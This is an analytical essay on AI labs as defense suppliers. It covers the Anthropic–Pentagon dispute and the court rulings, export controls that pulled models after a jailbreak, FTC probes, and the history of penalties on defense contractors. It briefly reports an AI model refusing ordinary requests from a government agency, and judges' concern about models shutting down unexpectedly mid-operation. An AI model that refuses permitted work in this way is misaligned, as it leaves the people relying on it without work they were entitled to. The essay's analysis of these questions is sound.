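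Some of the protections proposed in the 2027 bill were narrower than preemption. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies. Such an exemption could let labs divide up a market, but it could also let them agree on safety measures that competition law makes risky to discuss. The House also proposed limiting the purchasing rules that apply to commercial products, which Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, counts among the bill's pro-industry provisions. That would make it easier to sell to the Pentagon but would not change labs' obligations to the public.

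By November, people friendly to industry were asking Congress to keep AI out of the defense bill. Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), published on November 17 while the bill was still pending, opposed adding rules on AI chips, arguing that they would hurt the American chip industry. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, instead urged legislators to use the bill to restrict military AI. Both sides now see the defense act as a place where rules may be added, which departs from the 2025 plan.

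### Abiri's reply

Abiri accepts that AI matters a great deal to national security. His target, the "Regulation Sacrifice", rests on the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to security than any risk that oversight could reduce. He argues that this belief needs three assumptions to hold at once:

- A burst of speed must produce a lasting lead.
- Safety rules must slow development enough to matter in the race.
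- The security gained by arriving first must exceed the dangers of building and releasing AI with few safeguards.

Abiri argues that an American lead in AI would not last. He cites a public ranking in which users compare chatbots, where the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Abiri attributes this to how quickly ideas, people and published models move between countries, and to the falling cost of matching an earlier model. He concludes that deregulation accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

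The evidence on delay is weaker. Much of it comes from outside AI, such as from car emissions standards and British financial technology. Abiri also cites IBM, which cleared data more than 50% faster after adopting common standards for tracking where data came from, but that was the company's own program, not a law. He concedes that bad rules can be costly and reports that the Dodd-Frank banking law raised costs by more than $50 billion a year.

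Sacks's Chinese example provides evidence both for and against his argument. Baidu, a Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months in 2023 while regulators assessed it. China has had binding rules on generative AI since that year, which undermines Sacks's "obviously not". But the example also shows that requiring approval before release can delay a company by half a year, which is a long time if leads last only months.

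Finally, Abiri argues that deregulation creates its own security risks. In the near term he expects more cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, and later AI that helps small groups make biological weapons. Further out, he fears that countries will race to deploy systems that nobody can control. An adversary can steal or copy a dangerous model from a careless lab, so a country that races without safeguards may arm its rivals.

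### How large the lead is now

Current figures support Abiri on the size of the lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market, which come from American labs. The lead has survived, though Abiri's numbers from early 2025 might have led a reader to expect it to vanish. Those numbers are percentages on a chatbot ranking, which don't convert into months, so it is unclear whether the gap has grown or shrunk since then.

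The real lead is larger than three months because American labs have stronger models that they haven't released and China is short of chips. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Supporters of the race can also argue that a lead will start to compound as AI does more of the research behind the next generation of models. If so, even a few months could be decisive, and Abiri's comparison of temporary benefits with permanent risks would fail.

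But a lead in models becomes a military advantage only when the military uses those models. If replacing one model with another takes about seven months, as the Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic suggests, a three-month lead can disappear before the better model reaches soldiers. How quickly the military adopts AI may well matter more than how quickly labs release it, and state safety laws don't affect military adoption.

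How much a rule slows a lab depends on what it requires. A rule that delayed each release by two weeks would use up about 15% of a three-month lead, and a six-month review like Baidu's would use up all of it. The California law requires no approval before release, and American labs have released several generations of models since it took effect. They might have moved slightly faster without it, but the difference is unlikely to be months. So the race argument has very little force against the state laws that preemption would remove.

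The evidence for Abiri's claim about security risks is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. A criminal with a downloaded model may be able to do to a computer network next summer whatever the frontier labs' models can do today. That fits Abiri's picture of dangerous abilities spreading quickly, but much of the spread comes from Chinese developers, whom no American state can regulate. American rules can make theft harder, reveal failures sooner, and give defenders a few months to prepare, but they can't contain the technology. Abiri's case is weaker where it seems to promise containment.

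### The same premise as a reason for stricter rules

If AI labs hold the technology that decides military power, a government might reasonably want to guard them the way it guards nuclear facilities. Arnold (2025) argues for this in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, accepts nearly all of the race argument, including the danger that China will develop human-level AI first. He thinks the labs are "strategic national assets" that Washington mistakenly treats as ordinary companies.

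His evidence is the labs' poor security. He cites an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had unusual access to the labs. The report described attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000, and Chinese components that could provide routes for spying and sabotage. If China can steal a lab's research, working faster doesn't give the lab a lead, which is a simpler objection to light regulation than any of Abiri's.

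Arnold wants rules that get stricter as models become more dangerous. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated, and developers of intermediate ones would face mandatory safety evaluations and disclosure. For the most dangerous models, the government would audit the data centers, vet the staff and treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He hopes that defense-minded legislators who resist ordinary regulation would accept this, partly because the government would share the cost.

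These rules would bind labs more tightly than anything in California or New York, but they would protect models from spies, while the state laws are meant to protect the public from the models. A lab with excellent security could still hide a serious failure. Secrecy could make hiding it easier, since a company cannot publish a full safety report on a model that the government has classified, and a state attorney general might never see the evidence. Arnold has written at length about the harms of government secrecy and says he values transparency, but his highest tier would move oversight away from the states and the public and toward federal agencies, some of which would also be the labs' customers.

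## The argument that defense work brings more state control, and the Anthropic dispute

Arnold wants Congress to put the labs under tighter federal control. Others think defense contracts already give the government some of that control, a view that could be called the leverage argument. Officials have ways to reward and punish a military supplier that they don't have with other businesses, and they gain more as the supplier moves closer to military operations. On this view, defense work makes a lab less free, and any protection it gets is a favor that the executive branch can withdraw.

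### How a customer gains leverage

A lab with only private customers is subject to general laws, which officials have to enforce in court. A defense supplier also accepts the terms of a federal contract, which favor the government. The government can usually end a contract whenever it likes, paying for completed work but not for the profit the supplier expected from the rest. Auditors can examine a supplier's costs, though they do this much less for commercial software sold at a fixed price than for a warship paid for at cost. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

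If a lab falsely told the Pentagon that it had tested a model for a dangerous failure, and the government lost $50 million as a result, the lab could owe $150 million. That is 150 times California's maximum for one violation of its AI safety law. In this respect, a military supplier has more to fear from lying about safety than a lab that has never sold the government anything. But the Justice Department has a great deal of control over such cases, and can ask the court to dismiss even those that whistleblowers bring on the government's behalf. An administration could therefore pursue a supplier it dislikes and let a friendly one go.

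A dominant buyer can also punish a company by refusing to buy from it. A company that builds bombers has hardly anyone else to sell them to, but the Pentagon accounts for a much smaller share of an AI lab's sales. Anthropic's 2025 award was worth at most $100 million a year for two years, less than 1% of the company's annualized revenue in early 2026. Officials who want real power over a lab need to affect its sales to other customers.

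Some people who describe this leverage approve of it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks it can't also expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The Washington Examiner opinion column *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* compared Anthropic's limits on Claude to Boeing selling the F-18 with a list of things the buyer can't bomb, though the columnist also thought Anthropic was free to choose its customers. Anthropic, by contrast, has told the courts that American companies now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

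### The contract and the two refused uses

Anthropic began 2026 as a trusted government supplier. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's security agency had vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. A month after the July 2025 award, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes this history, mostly from undisputed facts.

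The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work with fewer restrictions than the commercial product. Anthropic allowed the military to use it for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contract terms. Once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic couldn't see what users asked it to do, alter it or shut it down.

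The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other frontier model in such a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Judging by the public record, the two sides were arguing about what the Pentagon might do later.

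The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, during discussions about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so exempting Anthropic would now have meant departing from a general policy.

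The January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, worsened the dispute. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the military used Claude in the raid. When Anthropic asked about the Pentagon's use of the model, officials reportedly began to worry that the company might try to limit them. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection to that use.

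At a February 24 meeting with Amodei and his colleagues, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. He also warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct companies to put defense orders first and gives those that obey some immunity from lawsuits.

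Lin later noted that the two threats were inconsistent, because using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while a designation would have implied that it was a danger. Both threats fit the leverage argument, however, because Hegseth responded to the possibility that he couldn't replace Anthropic by threatening to take away its right to refuse.

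### The February 27 order and the designations

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the department exclude a supplier as a danger to national-security systems. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies including the State Department and the General Services Administration began cutting off the company within hours.

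The ban on contractors put far more revenue at risk than the Pentagon contract was worth. Anthropic told the court that the measures would eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the 2025 award. Anthropic had reason to estimate high, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. The leverage argument therefore holds even for a lab that earns little from the Pentagon, as long as officials can frighten its private customers.

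The Pentagon still wanted a deal even as it acted against Anthropic. In a March 2 memo, Michael called the company an "unacceptable national security threat", and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, which the law firm Jones Walker distinguishes in its account of the case. The Pentagon's supply-chain statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a company from contracts for national-security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers purchasing across the federal government. Congress passed both to address sabotage and tampering, but the Pentagon statute covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 act covers the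 risk that "any person" might do so.

Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to a federal appeals court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In San Francisco it challenged the designation under the Pentagon statute, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. In Washington it asked the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to overturn the designation under the 2018 act.

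The early rulings were split. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked everything Anthropic had challenged in San Francisco. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic, but the government-wide order and the ban on contractors stayed blocked.

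The Justice Department also retreated from Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers told the San Francisco court that military contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said that, under a general license, contractors could use it to write software for a national-security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. If those limits hold, officials can restrict much less of a lab's private business than Hegseth claimed.

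### The San Francisco ruling

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a battle. By the summer it no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It argued instead that Anthropic might slip something harmful into a future version, and that the Pentagon could not trust the company because of its hostility in the press.

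Lin found that this didn't meet the Pentagon statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The statute also requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the government's records showed that he had. She found no legal authority for his ban on contractors' ordinary business with Anthropic.

She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The Pentagon had accepted the same two prohibitions for two years, while praising the company and clearing it for secret work. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's statement and attacked the company's ideology. In his memo, Michael counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. His friendly email of March 4 was hard to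 reconcile with the fear that Anthropic was a saboteur.

Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, which limits what Anthropic won. The company lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his powers, and Lin found that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken no final action that she could overturn.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

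On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), they found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems posed a risk covered by the act, because limits Anthropic trains into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and because the company had disagreed with the Pentagon over whether its contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Defense News quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

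Lin's order makes the evidence for this fear look weaker. In San Francisco, the government had repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem when it found out. Still, the majority's concern doesn't require bad faith, since a well-meaning supplier could also build a model that refuses an order at the wrong moment. The reason for the refusal would matter very little to a commander.

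The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The judges found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. They wrote that weighing the technology's risks was a job for the president and the secretary.

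Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fall within the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The central question is whether a supplier can be a security risk without intending harm. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

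The two rulings conflict only in part. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a refused contract term can plausibly explain. Lin also considered an order to every federal agency and a ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, and a disagreement over military uses explains neither well. Anthropic may have lost its place in the Pentagon because of the refusal and received the wider punishment because of the public criticism. The courts do disagree about whether retaliation played a part in the designation itself, since both were judging the same decision by the same officials.

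The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for other suppliers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened what can count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors unsure where they stand. If refusing a contract term can help make a company a security risk, the Pentagon can do more than switch suppliers when a company refuses.

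That may change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three is a small sample, but the cases are relevant.

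### What Congress did

If defense work leads legislators to protect AI labs, Anthropic's dispute gave them a good opportunity to do so. The military valued the company's product, former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported it in court, and a defense secretary had tried to cut it off from much of its business. But Congress did little. Senators from both parties sent a letter urging the two sides to settle. Most public statements came from Democrats, including Senators Chris Coons, Edward Markey and Mark Kelly, while Republicans were reluctant to side with either the Pentagon or Anthropic. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, offered an amendment meant to protect companies in Anthropic's position, but it failed.

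No sitting member of Congress filed a brief in the court case either. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs in support of Anthropic and one, from Thayer, in support of the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians and several trade associations backed the company.

Congress had also not passed any law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability by late April, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service said Congress could turn the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomous weapons into law, require the department to report more, or refuse to fund particular uses of AI. These measures would restrict the Pentagon without giving Anthropic special treatment, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons would have settled half of the dispute in the company's favor.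 The pending defense bill for fiscal 2027 could still include such a ban.

This is evidence against the idea that defense work wins a lab protection from legislators, at least for a lab in Anthropic's position, but it comes from a conflict with the Pentagon. A legislator who doesn't want to overrule the defense secretary on a purchase might still vote to exempt a military supplier from a state safety law, especially if the Pentagon asked for it. Anthropic had also been a large supplier for only a year or two, while the big prime contractors have had decades to build relationships in Congress.

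### Other federal actions in 2026

The administration also used powers over AI labs that were unrelated to their contracts. The June executive order on early access to new models called for a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It allowed them back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026). The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

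Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. A column quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026) explains how they could also cut off Americans' access to a model. The department barred anyone outside the United States, and any foreign national inside it, from using Fable, and Anthropic took this to mean it had to shut the model down. A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, triggered the order. *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the government singled Anthropic out, because other leading models had the same weakness, and notes that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees.

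The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the action rushed, opaque and legally dubious, but also noted that Anthropic had long urged governments to take the power to block unsafe models. Whatever the motive, officials stopped the sale of a frontier lab's best models over a safety problem, which no state law on frontier AI allows. If defense work had made the labs untouchable, this should not have happened. But Anthropic was no longer a supplier in good standing, so its treatment is weak evidence of how officials would treat a lab that the Pentagon was happy with.

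OpenAI is more useful for that purpose because it had signed an agreement for classified work in February. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

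The commission is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so a lab that misleads customers about the safety of its models could face a federal case without any new AI law. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. The commission has not penalized anyone so far, and regulators drop many investigations. But it opened this one under an administration whose AI policy called for reviewing earlier investigations that might burden the industry, and the investigation included a company that was supplying the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms.

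### Protection that depends on compliance

Defenders of the shield argument can reasonably reply that Anthropic was punished for refusing the government's terms, and that defense work might still protect a lab that accepts them.

The way the Pentagon treated Anthropic's competitors supports this. xAI quickly agreed that its model Grok would have no restrictions. OpenAI announced its classified deal the day after Anthropic's designation and claimed red lines much like Anthropic's. But an analysis in Lawfare found that the published contract language was weaker. Its limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy required human control, and Hegseth can rewrite department policy. So the Pentagon would sign with a company that publicly opposed the same uses, as long as officials kept the final say. The federal government later went to court on xAI's side, which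 is the sort of help a cooperative lab would get if the reply is right.

Michael's email also suggests that Anthropic could still have reached a deal a day after Hegseth formally called it a danger. Lin thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. In court, though, the government argued that the risk would have remained under any contract, because Anthropic might secretly alter a model to suit its own moral views. If officials believed that, accepting the terms would not have saved the company. Their behavior in early March is better evidence of what they believed than a legal argument written months later.

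If the reply counts every punished lab as disobedient and every lab left alone as obedient, no outcome could count against it. Testing it requires cases in which compliance is clear before the government acts, and OpenAI is the best available. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 but gave Anthropic an order. This fits the idea that cooperative labs get gentler treatment, though a government rarely needs to order a company that has already agreed. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both companies. If it drops the case against OpenAI and pursues Anthropic for similar conduct, the reply will look much stronger. If it penalizes OpenAI, compliance with the Pentagon will have given the company little protection from other federal agencies.

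Conditional protection would also have odd effects on safety. The Pentagon required suppliers to accept every lawful military use, and on Lin's reading they also had to avoid embarrassing the administration in public. A lab could meet both conditions while hiding a dangerous failure from California's attorney general. Anthropic met neither, and it was being punished for limits it had adopted partly because it thought its own model wasn't reliable enough. Greater state control over a lab is therefore no substitute for enforcing safety rules, and in this case the Pentagon used its considerable leverage to remove safety restrictions.

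## What protection defense contractors have had

Anthropic had been selling to national security agencies for about two years when the Pentagon turned against it. Lockheed Martin and Boeing have been selling to the military for most of a century, and people who predict that AI labs will become untouchable usually have companies like these in mind. They assume that the big contractors are protected. Watchdog groups agree, and can point to many frauds that ended in a fine and then new contracts. Contractors have long disagreed, complaining of resident auditors, heavy penalties and programs that one bad budget can end.

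The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a company can pay hundreds of millions of dollars over a fraud and keep every contract, or lose a giant program without having broken any law. How relevant this history is to AI labs depends on which consequences the contractors escaped and why.

### What fraud has cost contractors

The classic study is *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* by Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999). They collected press reports of publicly traded companies that the government had investigated, indicted or suspended for defrauding the military, beginning in the 1980s, when enforcement was getting tougher. They compared companies on the Pentagon's yearly list of its 100 largest contractors, which they treated as the influential ones, with companies not on the list.

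They measured the damage with an event study, which estimates how much of a stock's movement on a given day came from a piece of news. The researcher first works out how the stock usually moves with the market, and then subtracts that expected movement from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

*a* and *b* come from the stock's behavior in an earlier period. Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the stock normally rises and falls one-for-one with the market. If the market rises 1% on the day newspapers report a fraud investigation and the stock falls 2%, the abnormal return is −3%. For a company worth $2 billion, that is a loss of $60 million, which is investors' guess at the total cost of the news to the company, including fines, legal fees and lost business.

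The accused companies lost value on average, but the top-100 contractors lost much less than the unranked ones. Only the unranked companies went on to earn less revenue from the government. Karpoff and his colleagues concluded that influential contractors were penalized lightly.

Company size could explain part of the gap in share prices. If investors expect a case to cost $20 million, a company worth $500 million should lose 4% of its value, and one worth $20 billion should lose 0.1%. Investors will also barely react to one more report about a giant contractor they know is always under investigation. But neither point explains the difference in later government revenue, which probably arose because the big companies had political allies or because the government had nobody else to buy from. These two explanations are hard to tell apart in the data, and they have very different implications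 for AI labs, which have many political allies but also many competitors.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) looked at the contracts themselves in a more recent study, *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, which covers 296 whistleblower lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act between 2000 and 2012. Because the lawsuits were filed at different times, the researchers could compare each accused company's contracts before and after its lawsuit with those of companies not accused in the same period.

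The agencies that had allegedly lost money did not cut the total value of their contracts with the accused company, but they moved about 14% of their cost-plus contracts to fixed prices. Cost-plus contracts reimburse a supplier's costs and add a profit, while under a fixed price the supplier gains nothing by inflating costs. An agency buying $100 million a year from a company, half of it at cost-plus, would shift about $7 million to fixed prices and still spend $100 million. When a case ended in a settlement, the agency then reduced its purchases from the company by about 15%.

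That penalty is larger than one would expect from the shield argument, but far short of exclusion. It seems reasonable that agencies waited for the investigation to end, since the government declines to pursue most whistleblower suits. The study covers the whole federal government and doesn't separate essential suppliers from the rest, so it doesn't show whether Lockheed Martin would lose 15% of its business after a settlement, though that seems unlikely.

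Two Air Force investigators, McLaughlin and Rowe (2019), studied whether fines deter defense contractors from further fraud. *Fraud in the DoD*, their study for the Naval Postgraduate School, covers 511 fraud cases involving 96 contractors between 1995 and 2018, with $13.5 billion in fines. They found little or no relationship between the fines a company paid and how often it committed fraud afterwards, even when they allowed for delays of up to five years.

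The size of the penalties helps explain why. The five biggest weapons makers on their list (Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman) accounted for 253 cases and about $3.9 billion in penalties over 24 years. That is roughly $160 million a year for all five combined, compared with $119 billion in defense contracts in 2018 alone. However, the missing correlation is weak evidence that fines don't deter. Companies that cheat more also get fined more, which could hide a deterrent effect, and the researchers had data on company size and market value for only six of the years.

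### Suspension and debarment

A company that depends on government contracts has most to fear from being excluded from new ones. An official in one agency can suspend a contractor, usually while an investigation or prosecution is under way, or debar it, usually for up to three years. Either decision applies across the federal government. The company keeps its existing contracts but can't win new ones unless an agency head finds "compelling reasons" to make an exception.

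A conviction doesn't automatically lead to debarment. The rules treat debarment as a way to protect the government from untrustworthy suppliers, so officials have to decide whether the company is responsible now. A company that has fired the culprits and hired an ethics officer can argue that it is. It often signs an administrative agreement, promising training, outside monitoring and better controls in exchange for staying eligible. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on Contracting Fraud* (2011) explains that officials generally presume a company is responsible again once it has settled a civil case. This presumption gives contractors a strong reason to settle.

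The 2011 report, which Congress had requested, identified 54 contractors that prosecutors had charged with fraud over ten years and more than 300 that had settled or lost civil cases. Many continued to receive defense money. A follow-up covering 2013 to 2017 listed 1,059 criminal cases and 409 convicted businesses, according to Aftergood's *Defense Contracting Fraud* (2019). In those years the Pentagon signed contracts worth more than $334 billion with companies that had been indicted, fined or convicted for fraud or had settled fraud cases. McLaughlin and Rowe are wrong to say that fraud "permeated" that $334 billion, because the figure covers everything the Pentagon bought from those companies, and most of that work was presumably honest.

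*Federal Contractor Misconduct*, a 2002 report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), examined 43 of the government's largest contractors, which together received over 45% of federal contract dollars in 1999. Since 1990, 16 of them had been convicted of a total of 28 crimes, but only one had been suspended or debarred. The government suspended General Electric's aircraft engine division after it pleaded guilty to diverting millions of dollars in military aid meant for Israel, and lifted the suspension five days later.

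One case in POGO's report resembles what people fear from an AI lab. In 1990 Northrop pleaded guilty to 34 counts of falsifying tests on a nuclear-armed cruise missile and on the Harrier jet. Three years after investigators discovered the fraud, the Air Force still had no hope that the missile would work in combat. The prosecutor told the Air Force that if any case warranted debarment, this one did. Northrop paid a $17 million fine and was free to bid for new contracts the next day.

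POGO gives several reasons why large companies escape exclusion. They can afford lawyers and the costly compliance programs that administrative agreements require, and they can charge those costs to a government contract unless the agreement forbids it. Officials also lacked a central record of past misconduct. The most important reason is that the government often relies on a single company for a major weapon, which the mergers of the 1990s made more common. A Pentagon office that spent three years handling only General Electric's violations, and recovered $221.7 million, concluded that exclusion was "not a threatening remedy" for a major contractor.

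For comparison, the same report notes that the government suspended Enron, the energy company, and Arthur Andersen, its accounting firm, in March 2002. Both were very large, and Enron had been a major political donor, but agencies could buy energy and accounting elsewhere. This suggests that being hard to replace protects a company more than size and political connections do. The comparison is imperfect because Enron was already bankrupt and its political allies had good reason to distance themselves from it.

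Exclusion has become rarer. POGO reported that agencies took 5,179 actions to suspend or debar someone in fiscal 2014, 2,130 of them in the Defense Department. At the agencies that Law360's *Suspension and Debarment* tracks, exclusions fell by half from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2023. Robbins and Nguyen (2025), both former debarring officials, called the fiscal 2025 level "shockingly low" in *Suspension And Debarment* and again found that agencies exclude small American companies far more often than large ones.

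Not all of this is favoritism. The Pentagon had more than 235,000 contractors in 2011, almost all of them small, so most exclusions would fall on small companies even under perfectly equal treatment. A tiny company can also be entirely fraudulent, which a company with 100,000 employees can't be. Robbins and Nguyen think part of the decline comes from officials contacting companies before excluding them, which lets the companies fix problems. These warnings may well improve behavior, but a company needs a compliance department and an experienced lawyer to make good use of them.

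### Boeing

In July 2003 the Air Force suspended the three Boeing units that built and sold rockets, after finding that the company had held thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents during a 1998 competition to launch military satellites. The Air Force also moved seven launches to Lockheed and disqualified Boeing from three more, according to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*. Officials had meant the suspension to last 60 to 90 days, but it lasted 20 months, the longest ever for a major defense contractor, and the Air Force estimated Boeing's lost revenue at about $1.2 billion, according to Warwick's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*.

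The rest of Boeing could still bid for new work, and $1.2 billion was a little over 2% of the company's revenue for a single year. The Air Force also waived the ban when Lockheed couldn't do a launch. It did so in August 2003, and again in September to buy a Boeing rocket for a spy satellite launch from California. In *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II* (U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, 2003), Peter Teets, the under secretary of the Air Force, explained that no other company could do the job.

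Officials knew their dependence on Boeing was a problem. They said they would help Lockheed build a $220 million launch pad on the West Coast, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003). But when Teets lifted the suspension in March 2005, he said he did so partly because the country needed two working launch systems, and he planned to help pay Boeing's costs until the next contracts. The government had been able to suspend Boeing because it had a second supplier, but its wish to keep both limited how long the suspension could last.

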